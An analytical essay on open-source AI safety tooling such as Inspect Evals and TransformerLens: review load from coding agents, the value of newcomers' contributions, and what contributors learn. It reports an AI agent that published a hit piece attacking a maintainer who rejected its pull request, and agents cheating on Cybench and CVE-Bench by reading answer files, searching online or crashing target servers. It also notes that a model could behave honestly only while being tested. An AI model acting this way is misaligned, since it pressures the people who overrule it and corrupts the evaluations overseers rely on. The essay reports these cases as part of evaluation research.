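Inspect Evals would have had too much to maintain even without coding agents. Agents create a different problem because they are well suited to many of the tasks that maintainers set aside for newcomers. When a task has a clear specification and an automatic check, an agent can keep changing its code until the check passes.

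Matplotlib's maintainers faced this problem in February 2026. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, had found a way to make a small part of the library faster. He wrote it up as a good first issue, describing the solution and measuring the speedup. This took longer than making the change himself would have, but he wanted to give a beginner something to learn on.

An AI agent submitted the change instead, using an account called crabby-rathbun (Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to act online by itself. Shambaugh closed the pull request. Matplotlib requires new code to come with a person who can show that they understand it, a rule the maintainers introduced after a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents, as Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

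The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of feeling threatened. The agent also made a serious objection, that maintainers ought to judge code on its merits. Shambaugh had closed the pull request because of who wrote it, without finding anything wrong with the code. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

The maintainers replied that faster code was only one of their goals. They also had to limit how much they reviewed, and they wanted to bring beginners into the project. An agent that solves a practice issue wastes the effort that went into preparing it. Shambaugh added that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, and that the policy would change as agents became more reliable.

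This is a good answer for an issue whose main purpose was teaching. If Shambaugh had only wanted the faster code, he could have written it himself in less time. It is weaker for ordinary bugs, because users benefit from a correct fix whoever writes it. For those bugs, the case for refusing agents depends on how much work it takes to review their contributions.

The issue had included a solution and measurements, but nobody had settled whether the change was a good idea. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. They would have rejected a human's version too, though a beginner would at least have learned something from the explanation.

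It is unclear how much the agent did on its own. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that a person could easily have told it to. The agent's anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh.

### Different rules for people who use agents

According to Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, the maintainers now close any AI-generated pull request on a good first issue. On other issues, people may use AI to understand the code, get ideas or proofread their comments, but not to solve problems they couldn't have solved without it. The maintainers ask contributors to disclose any use of AI in the form for new pull requests. They can't directly check what someone could have done alone, though they may notice when a contributor can't explain the code.

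Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* says that pull requests and comments from coding agents are overwhelming the project. The maintainers ask first-time contributors not to use agents to create issues or pull requests, and will probably close without review any pull request that looks agent-written. Other contributors may use AI if they check every changed line, run the relevant tests, disclose the AI's help and coordinate with the maintainers first.

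The maintainers argue that they could have run an agent themselves, so someone who runs one and passes on the result is "merely a middleman". They also no longer want pull requests that fix a single typo or minor style issue, which they used to accept. This removes one of the easiest ways to make a first contribution.

Inspect Evals was more welcoming in the guide it published after the change in May. It encouraged contributors to use agents and provided written workflows for the agents to follow. An agent following these workflows must record anything it is unsure about in a separate file. In one workflow, the agent is instructed to attempt an item if its confidence is medium and leave the item alone if its confidence is low.

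A person had to review and test all code before submitting it. Contributors could let an AI write pull request descriptions, but they had to answer the maintainers' comments themselves, because the maintainers did not want to talk to an unlabelled AI. The maintainers believed that a person and an agent working together currently do better than either alone.

All three projects hold a person responsible for the code, so they mainly disagree about whether code from a beginner using an agent is worth reviewing. Some projects still have few restrictions. LM Evaluation Harness, another evaluation framework, welcomes contributions and requires first-time contributors to agree to a licence.

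### More code for the same reviewers

Neither Hugging Face's guide nor Matplotlib's gives figures for the surge. The most detailed evidence on how AI affects review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

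AI probably caused only part of this increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and accounted for other trends by comparing them with coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Its main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of about 14% and 18%, but chance can't be clearly ruled out for either result.

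Human review did not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise as a result. But that share is a crude measure of quality, especially for research software. For example, it would not count a TransformerLens hook that returns the wrong activation until somebody noticed the error.

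Open-source projects may have a harder time than this company. The company employs its authors and reviewers, so it can ask more of its staff to review and can expect an author to be around next month to fix a mistake. Anyone online can submit code to an open project, but the number of reviewers may not grow at all.

Review has so far changed less in public AI repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17% of their pull requests contained traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80% of the rest both before and after agents came into use.

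Pull requests with traces of AI use typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than others, but weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active people may account for it. These figures also don't capture AI use that left no trace, and they count a pull request as reviewed if it received a single formal review, however brief.

AI-written code may take slightly more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If every round takes equally long, that adds about 7 minutes to a one-hour review. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, although AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Neither difference would overwhelm a project by itself, so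 the number of submissions is probably the bigger problem.

### When the maintainer has an agent too

Agents also reduce how much time a newcomer can save a maintainer. At a merge rate of 42.2%, the break-even review time is 1.7 hours for a task that would take the maintainer four hours. If an agent lets the maintainer finish the same task in half an hour, the break-even review time falls to about 13 minutes (0.422 × 30 minutes).

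| Maintainer's own time for the task | Review at break-even, 42.2% merge rate | Review at break-even, 61.9% merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 101 minutes | 149 minutes |
| 2 hours | 51 minutes | 74 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 13 minutes | 19 minutes |

Better pull requests would help only up to a point. Even if every one merged, they would save time only if each review took less than the 30 minutes the maintainer would spend making the change with an agent. The maintainer spends part of that half hour checking what the agent wrote. If checking takes 20 minutes, reviewing a stranger's pull request takes at least as long, so these pull requests save time only if more than two thirds of them merge. This supports Hugging Face's argument about middlemen.

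Duplicate submissions make the problem worse. If ten people submit agent-written fixes for the same issue, the project can use at most one, so the merge rate can't exceed 10%. If the maintainer could fix the issue in half an hour, reviewing all ten submissions would save time only if the reviews averaged less than three minutes each.

The half-hour figure is only an assumption, and many tasks will take longer. Even if an agent doubled a maintainer's output, a four-hour task would still take about two hours. In code repositories that the company created before 2022, He and colleagues found a gain of only about 12%, which could be due to chance. They also cite Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, who found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI. That study used tools from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, but it shows that writing code faster doesn't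 always mean finishing sooner.

A coding agent is most likely to save a maintainer hours on tasks with clear requirements and results that tests can mostly check, such as writing a missing unit test or a routine TransformerLens adapter. It may save much less time on a bug whose cause nobody knows. This complicates the case for tooling work as a first project, because the clearly specified tasks people recommend to newcomers are the ones where their help loses the most value.

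### What a newcomer can still add

Hugging Face asks contributors to diagnose bugs clearly, because agents often work around a bug without finding its cause. The maintainers value a diagnosis that includes the first commit in which the bug appeared, which a tool called git bisect helps to find. The contributor tests a commit halfway between a working version and a broken one, discards the half that can't contain the change that caused the bug, and repeats. Searching 1,000 commits takes about ten tests. The contributor needs a reliable way to tell whether each tested version has the bug.

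Newcomers can also check whether a reported bug is real. Users often blame the library for a problem with their own computer's setup, or suggest a fix that wouldn't work. Hugging Face finds that many agents accept what users say too readily. A newcomer who tries to reproduce the bug with a short program may save the maintainers from reviewing a fix for a problem that doesn't exist.

Contributors can also help by looking for the same bug in similar models, since agents often fix one model in a way that makes it inconsistent with the others. For example, a TransformerLens contributor who knew about the misplaced hook in OLMo 2 could check other models that normalise in the same places.

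A maintainer could tell an agent to do any of these things, and agents will probably need less instruction as they improve. Inspect Evals states that people and agents work best together, but limits this claim to current agents. For now, a newcomer can help by running the checks, understanding the results and answering questions about them. This takes more effort than passing on an agent's work, but leaves the maintainer less to do.

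Outsiders can still take on larger tasks too. Hugging Face invites them to add models that users have requested, starting with the most popular requests. Its maintainers offer to guide them through the work. People can also publish a model's code on Hugging Face's website without a pull request, although this code can be more fragile.

Inspect Evals' register and TransformerLens' external adapters also let people share work without merging it into the main project. Besides his merged pull requests, Duong published a package and wrote code for running evaluations from another framework, Harbor, in Inspect. Meridian Labs based its Inspect Harbor package on that code, and Inspect Evals now recommends the package for benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.0. But Duong already had experience with other safety libraries, and a beginner who publishes a package may never get users or a reviewer who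 points out its mistakes.

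## How much the contributions help safety research

Safety researchers may depend heavily on a tool and still lose almost nothing if one particular newcomer had never worked on it. A contribution to Inspect Evals, for example, is worth only as much as it improves the collection over what it would otherwise have been, and somebody else might have made the same change a week later. Nearly all the published evidence is about whole tools rather than individual contributions.

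### From a merged change to a better result

A merged change helps only if someone uses the part of the tool it changed. The change then has to save that person time or prevent an error, and that has to improve a piece of research or a decision. At each step, the newcomer deserves credit only for what would not have happened anyway.

Suppose a fault delays each person who runs into it by two hours, and five people run into it each month. It wastes ten hours a month until somebody fixes it, so fixing it a month sooner saves ten hours.

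| What would have happened without the newcomer | Research time saved |
|---|---|
| Another volunteer fixes the fault a week later | About 2 hours |
| A maintainer fixes it three months later | 30 hours |
| Nobody fixes it for two years | 240 hours |
| Nobody runs the evaluation | None |

The newcomer may write the same code in all four cases. If another volunteer was about to fix the fault and a maintainer spends two or three hours reviewing the newcomer's fix, the contribution saves no time overall.

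If a newcomer doesn't do a task that several people want to do, or that an agent can do, it will probably still get done soon. Inspect Evals has a written workflow in which a coding agent receives a link to a failed run of the project's slow tests, finds the failing test, fixes it and submits a pull request. A newcomer who fixes the same test may save the project only a day. Inspect users can also get benchmarks that already exist in Harbor without a volunteer porting them by hand. UK AISI's *Evals*, the catalogue of evaluations for Inspect, includes benchmarks that come through the Inspect Harbor package, such as the coding test Aider Polyglot.

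The faults that go unfixed longest are probably the ones nobody has reported, because users worked around them privately or never noticed them. An unnoticed fault takes up nobody's time, so the calculation above gives it no weight, but it puts a wrong number into somebody's results. How much that matters depends on what the number is for. Arcadia Impact lists several uses of Inspect Evals, including running a familiar benchmark to check that a new model is connected properly. An error of three points hardly matters for that check, but it matters a lot to someone comparing two models whose true scores are four points apart.

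Corrections that change scores, including newcomers' bug fixes, also make new results harder to compare with old ones. In February 2026, Inspect Evals raised the time limit in its version of MLE-bench, which has models enter machine learning competitions. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses illustrative numbers in which GPT-4o makes a valid submission 90.9% of the time under the old limit and GPT-5 does so 95.5% of the time under the new one. Some or all of the gain may come from the extra time. To find out, a user has to run GPT-4o again on the new version or GPT-5 on the old one, which can be expensive with agents.

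### Who uses the tools

Arcadia Impact's 2025 funding request names four organisations that used Inspect Evals: UK AISI, the policy institute RAND, METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own) and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These are the users that developers of a safety tool would want. But the list doesn't show which of the 90 or so evaluations they ran, how often, or what they would have done without them.

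Five UK AISI staff members wrote in support of the request. Joe Skinner called the collection core to his research and valued having the same infrastructure for every experiment. Sid Black wrote that his team could test models on a much wider range of evaluations than before, and so make more general claims. Michael Schmatz found the collection useful as a set of examples for people writing their first evaluation. He also wrote that his team "used to" run its general capability tests "quite a bit", which suggests this use had declined. Art O'Cathain, who works on the Inspect framework, said that bug reports from people using the collection had helped guide the framework's development.

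Arcadia Impact says it included every statement it received, but all five came from the institute that co-founded and was funding the project. None of them contains an estimate of how many hours the collection saved or an example of a result that depended on a volunteer's change.

The evidence for the Inspect framework is broader. In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Mischa Spiegelmock of METR calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and says METR built its own cloud platform on top of it. Academic projects also use Inspect. *BenchMarker* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, runs on it and mentions AstaBench as another benchmarking project that adopted it. *BenchMarker* uses Inspect partly because others can easily extend the work and partly to encourage more people to use the framework, so adoption is sometimes an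 endorsement as well as a sign that the tool saved time. This evidence doesn't automatically apply to Inspect Evals, since METR could rely on the framework every day without running any benchmark that a volunteer ported.

SAELens and Neuronpedia rely on TransformerLens's hooks, so fixing a hook can help people who have never installed TransformerLens. This reliance is the clearest sign that TransformerLens is used. The number of models it supports, 9,000, is a poor measure of use because researchers may never study most of them.

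Other common measures have similar problems. A project's download count rises whenever an automated test reinstalls the package. Citations leave out government teams that publish little, and a researcher who cites a library may have used only a small part of it. The size of a collection depends on what people count. UK AISI advertises more than 200 ready-made evaluations in Inspect Evals, while the maintainers counted just over 120 in May 2026. UK AISI is probably counting tasks, because Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* also reports more than 200 tasks and notes that one evaluation can contain several.

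### Cybench, from shared code to published results

Schmatz made the most specific claim in the testimonials, that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a security test, on the copy in Inspect Evals. Government institutes have published several Cybench results. US AISI, as CAISI was then called, and UK AISI (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the challenges in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. In a later CAISI evaluation, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, scored 40%.

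It is unclear how much of this depended on the shared port. US AISI and UK AISI write that the American team took the publicly available code, changed it to use Inspect's agents, and fixed bugs in some of the challenges. Their description of the dataset doesn't mention Inspect Evals. The team may have started from the copy in Inspect Evals, or CAISI may have switched to that copy later. Either way, CAISI's engineers could adapt and repair a benchmark, so they would probably have run Cybench without the port, though with more work.

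Schmatz doesn't say who wrote the port. According to Allaire, Cybench was already in the collection when it launched in November 2024, and staff may well have written the port. So the best-documented case of a government using the collection may not involve newcomers' work.

It is also unclear how much the scores affected anyone's decisions. US AISI and UK AISI warn readers not to treat their results as evidence of whether o1 was safe or appropriate to release. A contributor who made those scores more accurate would have improved one part of a preliminary assessment.

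Faults in such a test can have very different effects. CAISI found that agents had read the answer to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file. CAISI doesn't say whose code caused the fault, but if the file was in the shared copy, a newcomer could have corrected the test for everyone by deleting one line. Other agents looked up Cybench answers on the internet. Hamin and Edelman, reporting on CAISI's logs, found that this accounted for at least 0.3% of runs, so preventing it would probably have changed the average score very little. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, another hacking test, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs, mostly by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

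Some faults lower scores instead. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, institutes from several countries ran Cybench and a second security benchmark on two models. The models encountered bugs in their virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model fails 60% of its tasks and encounters such bugs on 40% of those, fixing the bugs could raise its score by as much as 24 percentage points. The real gain would probably be smaller because, as UK AISI notes, the models could still have solved these tasks in other ways.

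### What users complained about

In September 2025, six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI answered Arcadia Impact's call for feedback. Their answers were much less positive than the testimonials. Users who didn't trust the implementations ran their own quality checks, which took time and repeated work others had already done. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed silently, producing a score even though a tool was misconfigured or the model had earned points by reward hacking.

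Users also had trouble with dependencies. When a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0, some evaluations stopped working. Other updates could change how an evaluation behaved without anyone noticing. Users who wanted a different scorer often had to edit the source code. Those running hundreds of copies at once struggled to coordinate them and handle errors.

These complaints, like the praise, helped Arcadia Impact's request, because they showed why the team needed more staff. But they are more informative than the praise because they describe specific faults and came from people who were running the evaluations for work such as testing models before release.

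Sharing a tool saves much less time if every organisation checks it separately. Suppose five organisations want the same benchmark and each would need 30 hours to port it, or 150 hours in total. One shared port that they all trust takes 30 hours and saves 120. If each organisation spends 12 hours checking it, the saving falls to 60. A newcomer who ran the port and the original side by side and published the logs could recover some of the 60 hours spent on checks. That may be more useful than porting another benchmark that only one organisation wants, because sharing that port would save no time for the others.

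The example assumes that all five organisations would have written their own version. Allaire argued for the collection partly because organisations often wouldn't, and because people were running fewer evaluations than they wanted to. Black's testimonial fits this. A port may let a small team run a test it would otherwise never have run, but this helps only if the port is correct.

Abbas and colleagues identify another kind of duplication, in which organisations use computing time to reproduce one another's results. They propose a shared database of trusted logs that record who ran what. With such a database, carefully running an existing evaluation could be a useful contribution, even without any changes to the code.

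### What the funders paid for

Nanda and Hobbhahn supported Inspect Evals for different reasons. Nanda based his case on the neglect of open-source tooling in general. He wrote that evaluations weren't his field, and he took the endorsements and the list of users as signs that the team was doing good work. His grant is weak additional evidence because he relied partly on the testimonials.

Hobbhahn knew the tools better, since Apollo had adopted Inspect. He had seen a few evaluations that people had ported competently or improved significantly. This is closer to evidence about contributions, though he doesn't say whether volunteers or paid engineers did the work. He thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a large funder, and he gave $10,000 himself. Nanda gave the last $20,000 of the $50,000 that the team wanted.

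Arcadia Impact planned to spend the money on staff, who would keep reviewing pull requests promptly and work on the users' complaints. It warned that if it had to cut its engineers' hours, most reviews and bug fixes would "essentially come to a halt". The funders' argument therefore supports paid maintenance most directly. It supports newcomers' work to the extent that this work and paid maintenance depend on each other, because users don't benefit from a pull request until somebody reviews it.

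Also, some tasks in a neglected tool may not be neglected. If good tooling lacks money and attention, a dependency conflict that nobody wants to untangle is probably neglected, but a well-defined issue that three volunteers want is not. A newcomer who relies on Nanda's argument should look for work that others avoid, which is often poorly specified.

Public contributor counts don't show how much of the existing code came from newcomers. The Inspect framework had over 50 contributors in November 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026. The 2024 figure, from Allaire, included people from other government institutes, leading AI companies and large safety organisations, many of whom were presumably experienced. Someone who corrected one line also counts the same as Duong, who had 28 pull requests merged into the framework. Contributions to TransformerLens looked less concentrated when Meyer cleared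 its backlog, with about 30 merged pull requests from around 20 people. But that was a single month, and the tally doesn't show which changes mattered most.

Some volunteers become maintainers, which may be worth more to a project than their early pull requests. Matt Fisher joined Arcadia Impact's engineering group as a volunteer in July 2024, and by January 2025 he was under contract as the main senior engineer for Inspect Evals. He was new to the project but already had 20 years of experience in software.

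### Whether the work also advances capabilities

Several people in AI safety told the former iOS developer that most evaluations advance AI capabilities more than safety. If a benchmark measures advanced mathematics, for example, a company can use it to see which changes improve its model's mathematics. The developer wasn't sure what to think. Jay Bailey, who had reviewed his code for Inspect Evals, replied that the critics had a point.

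Bailey suggested that anyone publishing an evaluation ask whether they would be comfortable with leading AI companies training on it or trying to raise their scores. They may not be comfortable with this for an evaluation of advanced mathematics, and would then have to decide whether the knowledge gained is worth it. Companies' efforts to score well might be welcome on the developer's own benchmark, which tests moral reasoning under uncertainty.

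By this test, much of Inspect Evals looks questionable. Abbas and colleagues sort the collection into nine categories, including coding, mathematics, reasoning and cybersecurity, and only one, safeguards, is named for safety. Few safety researchers would want companies to train models to score well on Cybench, which measures hacking skills. But a government needs to measure those skills to judge how much a model would help an attacker, so failing Bailey's test doesn't settle whether to publish an evaluation. Abbas and colleagues accept that evaluation tools are inherently dual-use, meaning people can use them for harm as well as safety, but say they limit the risk by concentrating on evaluations relevant to safety and working closely with safety organisations.

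The effect of a port also depends on what it adds to what is already public. According to Allaire, the collection includes most of the benchmarks that leading AI companies commonly report. Those companies evidently have working versions, so another port does little for their capabilities. Smaller developers may benefit more, because Inspect lets them run a complicated benchmark with one command. But like the leading companies, a well-staffed institute could have managed without the port, which reduces the expected benefit to safety.

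A favourable answer to Bailey's question can be wrong if the measure is poor. A developer might be happy for companies to train on a test of honesty, but a model could learn to recognise the test and behave honestly only during it. A company could also change its model's MACHIAVELLI score by correcting the format of the answers, without making the model any more ethical. A contributor who fixes the scoring makes it safer for companies to optimise for the test.

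The objection applies more strongly to training libraries such as TRL, because their code directly makes models better at something. Even a warning that a training run has stopped learning helps product teams as well as safety researchers. A newcomer worried about capabilities could choose work that mostly safety researchers need, such as a correct hook in TransformerLens or a more realistic simulated human in the imitation library.

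### When everyone uses the same faulty code

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can spread its errors across the research community. They also worry about a "monoculture", in which everyone runs the same tests and overlooks the same abilities.

Suppose five organisations each write their own version of a benchmark, and each version has a 10% chance of a serious error. There is a 41% chance that at least one is wrong, but only a one in 100,000 chance that all five are. If they all use one shared version with the same 10% chance of error, the average number of organisations with wrong results is still 0.5. But any error now affects all five, so comparing their scores no longer reveals it.

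The usual reply is that shared code gets more scrutiny. If review and use cut the chance of an error from 10% to 4%, the average number of organisations with wrong results falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Scrutiny can therefore make sharing better on average, but it doesn't remove the danger that Abbas and colleagues describe. There is still a 4% chance that every organisation is wrong at once, which is far higher than if each used its own version.

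Private code can contain serious errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports one in a scoring program that its researchers wrote themselves. When a model gave a long reply, the program could extract the letter "I" as the answer, although the options ran only from A to E. The error made a 15-point gap in scores look like 48 points. The researchers repeated the analysis under many different choices as a statistical check, but they found the error only by reading the raw outputs. If the scorer had been widely used, someone might have found the bug earlier, since many people would have run it on long replies.

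Contributed evaluations benefit from scrutiny only if someone checks them. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of 34 randomly chosen tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. Many of the tasks were ports, which contributors had rewritten in a shared format. An automated workflow flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that at least 12 of the 34, or 35%, were defective. In some, the grader rejected correct reference solutions. With so few tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The audit took place before release, and the team later did more checks and repairs, so it mainly shows how many faults ports can contain before close review. Entries in the Inspect Evals Register now get less human review than ports used to, so scrutiny is a weaker safeguard for new evaluations.

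Sharing makes a known error easier to correct. Inspect Evals gives every task a version number that must go up whenever a change could make old and new scores incomparable, so users can see that the task has changed. There is no similar way to warn people who copied a faulty scorer into private code.

Publishing evaluation logs and transcripts can also help. The SWE-bench coding benchmark has agents fix old bugs in real software, and some agents could find the later fix in the project's history. The benchmark's maintainers had published the logs behind its leaderboard, so others could check how much this had affected the results, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that their agents had no internet access during the benchmark, while its own did.

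## Whether contributors learn research judgment or only engineering

A fix that adds little to a tool may still be worth making if it teaches newcomers something they need for research. Contributors clearly practice engineering, but how much they practice research judgment depends on which decisions the task leaves to them, and a well-specified task leaves few.

### Four parts of research judgment

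Suppose a researcher sees a model give less accurate answers when the user sounds worried. She first has to decide whether the question is worth studying. Worried people may also write longer messages, so she needs a test that separates the two explanations, such as comparing calm and worried messages of equal length. If the effect reverses in French, she has to notice and find out whether the reversal is a clue or a bug in her code. She also has to decide when another week of experiments wouldn't change her mind, and stop.

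Tooling tasks differ in how much research judgment they exercise. If the cause of a bug is already known, the contributor usually has nothing left to investigate. A bug with an unknown cause gives more practice. Suppose a model's score on an evaluation drops from 70% to 55% after the evaluation is updated. The update may have changed how the scorer reads answers or how the questions are worded, or the developer may have changed the model in the same week. The contributor can run the new scorer on the old transcripts. If the score stays at 70%, the scorer didn't cause the drop. She can then run the old version of the evaluation on today's model. If that also gives about 55%, the new wording isn't needed to explain the drop, and the model has probably changed.

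Good documentation can take this exercise away. TransformerLens's debugging guide, for example, already contains the 64-bit test for rounding error. This saves contributors hours, but it also means they don't devise the test themselves, which is the part of the work most like research.

Contributors get the most practice in explaining anomalies when a port's scores disagree with the paper's. The scBench contributor, for instance, had to work out why a model solved far fewer tasks in his version than in the original. But the contributor doesn't choose the research question, since the port has to measure what the original measured.

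The stopping point is often settled too, which can teach a bad habit. Under the old Inspect Evals rule, contributors could stop once a port scored within 5% of the published result. If the published score is 60% and the port's true score is 65%, the port passes about 52% of the time on 100 questions, counting a gap of exactly 5 points as a match. A contributor who reruns it on fresh questions until it passes has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.48³) of succeeding within three attempts. Researchers make the same mistake when they keep adjusting an experiment until it gives the answer they expected.

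Designing a new feature leaves more decisions to the contributor. In 2024, one of the most common complaints about TransformerLens was that it didn't support the model a user wanted. Meyer listed three possible remedies: wrapping Hugging Face's models, letting people publish support for new models as plugins, or reorganising the settings so that models could share more code. He thought it very likely that none would be the final answer. The project later built versions of the first two, and the wrapper came out in version 3.0, about two years after he wrote. A designer therefore has to choose between options and decide when a design is good enough, sometimes waiting a long time to learn whether the choice was right. But this is judgment about what users need, and a person can become very good at it without learning how to test a claim about a model.

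| Part of research judgment | Bug fix | Port whose scores disagree | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Settled by the issue | Settled by the benchmark | Open, but about users' needs |
| Separating explanations | Open if nobody knows the cause | Open | Mostly limited to whether the feature works |
| Explaining anomalies | Open if nobody knows the cause | Open, and most of the work | Little, unless the designer also uses the feature |
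| Deciding when to stop | When the tests pass | When the scores match or the money runs out | Open |

### Learning by taking part

In a 1991 book, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger gave a well-known argument for starting with small tasks. They described how apprentices learn a trade by doing minor but real parts of it among experienced people, and called this legitimate peripheral participation. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, and learned to cut the cloth last. By then they had handled many garments and knew what a good cut had to achieve.

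A pull request could work in the same way. A newcomer who repairs a scorer sees how a complete evaluation fits together, and learns from the reviewer's objections what counts as evidence in that project that the repair is right. The checks at Inspect Evals also cover whether an evaluation's name matches what it measures, which is a good question to ask about any experiment. A newcomer will probably remember the question better after answering it about her own port than after reading it in a checklist.

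Contributors say they learned from the work, but they mostly describe learning about software. Pranshu, an engineer at the data company Cloudera, told Arcadia Impact that contributing had led to a better understanding of evaluation frameworks and more expertise in implementing them. None of the contributors' statements in that appeal mentions learning to design an experiment, but they were writing to support a maintenance project and had little reason to bring it up.

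Lave and Wenger also described some apprentice butchers in supermarkets who learned little because they spent their days wrapping meat where they couldn't watch the experienced butchers cut it. A newcomer who edits an adapter until an automated check passes may be in a similar position, because the researchers who will use the adapter work elsewhere.

What contributors learn also depends on the backgrounds of the experienced people on a project. Meyer and Larson, the recent maintainers of TransformerLens, both come from software engineering. A contributor can learn high standards for code from them, but may have to learn research from someone else. Reviews at Inspect Evals may teach more about research. The project's technical lead, Jay Bailey, was a research engineer at UK AISI and took part in MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, according to Arcadia Impact.

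### Feedback on one's own choices

The argument against tooling work as research training is that people learn judgment by making choices and seeing the results. A failed test can show a programmer within minutes that she picked the wrong constant, but a researcher may need months to find out that she picked a poor question, and even then she may not know whether the fault lay in the question or in her experiments. *A model of research skill*, an essay based on interviews with people who had done good research, suggests that research is harder to learn than programming because it gives worse feedback.

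Tooling work gives quick feedback, which is an advantage for learning the skills it covers. A contributor who finishes two small fixes a week gets feedback on her code about a hundred times a year, while a researcher whose questions take three months each gets feedback on her choice of questions four times. But if maintainers chose the problem, the test and the stopping point for every fix, the contributor still doesn't know whether she would have chosen well herself.

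It seems reasonable for newcomers to put off choosing their own research questions, a skill that may take years to learn. They can take a question from a mentor or extend a published paper, and first learn to write code, run experiments and read the results. The case for putting off designing tests and explaining anomalies seems weaker, because a newcomer can practise both within days on a small experiment of her own. For example, she could train a simple detector to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, then spend the rest of the week trying to fool it. She would probably learn more research judgment from this than from a week of bug fixes, even if nobody else ever used the result.

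Contributors can also practice research judgment on a specified task by making predictions. Before running a port, a newcomer can write down the score she expects and the most likely reason for any gap. Before opening a review, she can guess which parts the reviewer will question. She can learn something about her judgment from each wrong guess that she wouldn't learn from the finished code, and making these predictions takes none of the maintainer's time.

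### Where four contributors ended up

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, named Duong's four weeks of TransformerLens repairs among the top projects in its March 2024 course. He then helped maintain several other safety libraries and later worked full time on Inspect. In that work, he aimed to improve Inspect, add evaluations to it, test his fit as a software engineer for evaluations, and build a record that would help his career.

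Duong had planned to port benchmarks such as RE-Bench, but he gave priority to features and bugs in the framework itself. He worked on open issues in Inspect Evals when he was blocked or had nothing else to do. The features included a way to edit scores and support for letting Google's Gemini models operate a computer. He also wrote an example showing researchers how to intercept and change an agent's web requests. His work went well beyond small repairs, and other developers built packages on it. But his 56 merged pull requests did not quickly lead to a secure income. He had planned to stay two months but stayed seven, and he worked five of them unpaid while he looked for long-term funding.

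Matt Fisher moved faster, going from volunteer to paid engineer on Inspect Evals in six months. By September 2025 he was working 20 to 30 hours a week. Meyer became the maintainer of TransformerLens after Joseph Bloom, the developer of SAELens, asked if he was interested. Meyer had nearly 15 years of software experience and had become much more involved in AI safety over the previous nine months. He doesn't mention any earlier contributions to the library, so he may have started as its maintainer.

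The former iOS developer's three-week project was his first with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By the end, he thought maintaining a framework might be more interesting than writing benchmarks for it.

At least three of the four were already professional software engineers. Tooling work let them use their skills in AI safety, and they mostly ended up in engineering because they already knew it and, in Duong's case, because he had set out to test it. Their experience is weaker evidence about a student who has neither engineering nor research skills.

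These are also accounts of people who succeeded. They come from a grant report, a funding appeal, a release announcement and a blog post about changing careers, and people who gave up rarely appear in such sources.

None of the four accounts describes a contributor who went on to lead research. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because someone who leaves for a research job has no particular reason to tell the tool's maintainers. To find out, someone would have to follow everyone who made a first contribution in a given year and compare them with similar people who did a small research project instead.

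People also combine research with work on shared tools. Tania Sadhani was researching interpretability for her honours degree while working 10 to 15 hours a week on Inspect Evals. Bailey went from research engineering at UK AISI to leading the technical side of a shared tool.

### What employers say they lack

MATS Research, which runs the MATS mentoring programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its report calls research taste "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill" and defines it as the ability to find promising directions, scope projects, and set priorities without constant guidance. This mostly means deciding which question to pursue and when to stop, and a specification usually settles both in advance.

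The same employers also want people who can navigate large codebases and coordinate with other engineers. They recommended, among other things, that trainees contribute to shared code through pull requests, which newcomers do when they work on shared tools.

Contributing to a shared tool may also help with references. MATS Research found that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. A maintainer who has reviewed 25 of someone's pull requests can describe how quickly and carefully that person works, but can't say much about their research taste if the work never called for it. Some employers said that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

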